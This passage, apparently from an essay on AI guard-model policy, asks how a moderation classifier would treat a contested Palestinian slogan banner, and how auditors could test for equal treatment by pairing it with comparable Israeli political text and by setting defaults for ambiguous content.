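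To test for equal treatment, an auditor could pair the banner with the similar line in Likud's 1977 platform. The guard model should then allow both or block both, but the principle doesn't favour either choice. Another auditor might pair the banner with "Am Yisrael Chai" ("the people of Israel live"), which makes no claim to land. If the model allowed that slogan and blocked the banner, someone who hears the Palestinian phrase as a call for equal rights would see bias, while someone who hears it as a call for expulsion would see fair treatment.

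A public process would have to set a default for cases like this one. The guard model would allow the banner if the participants adopted AILuminate's approach of treating ambiguous text as benign, but would block it if they chose to block whatever a large minority considers threatening.

The five targets differ much less when the user only asks what the slogan means, because none of them gives much reason for a guard model to block an explanation.
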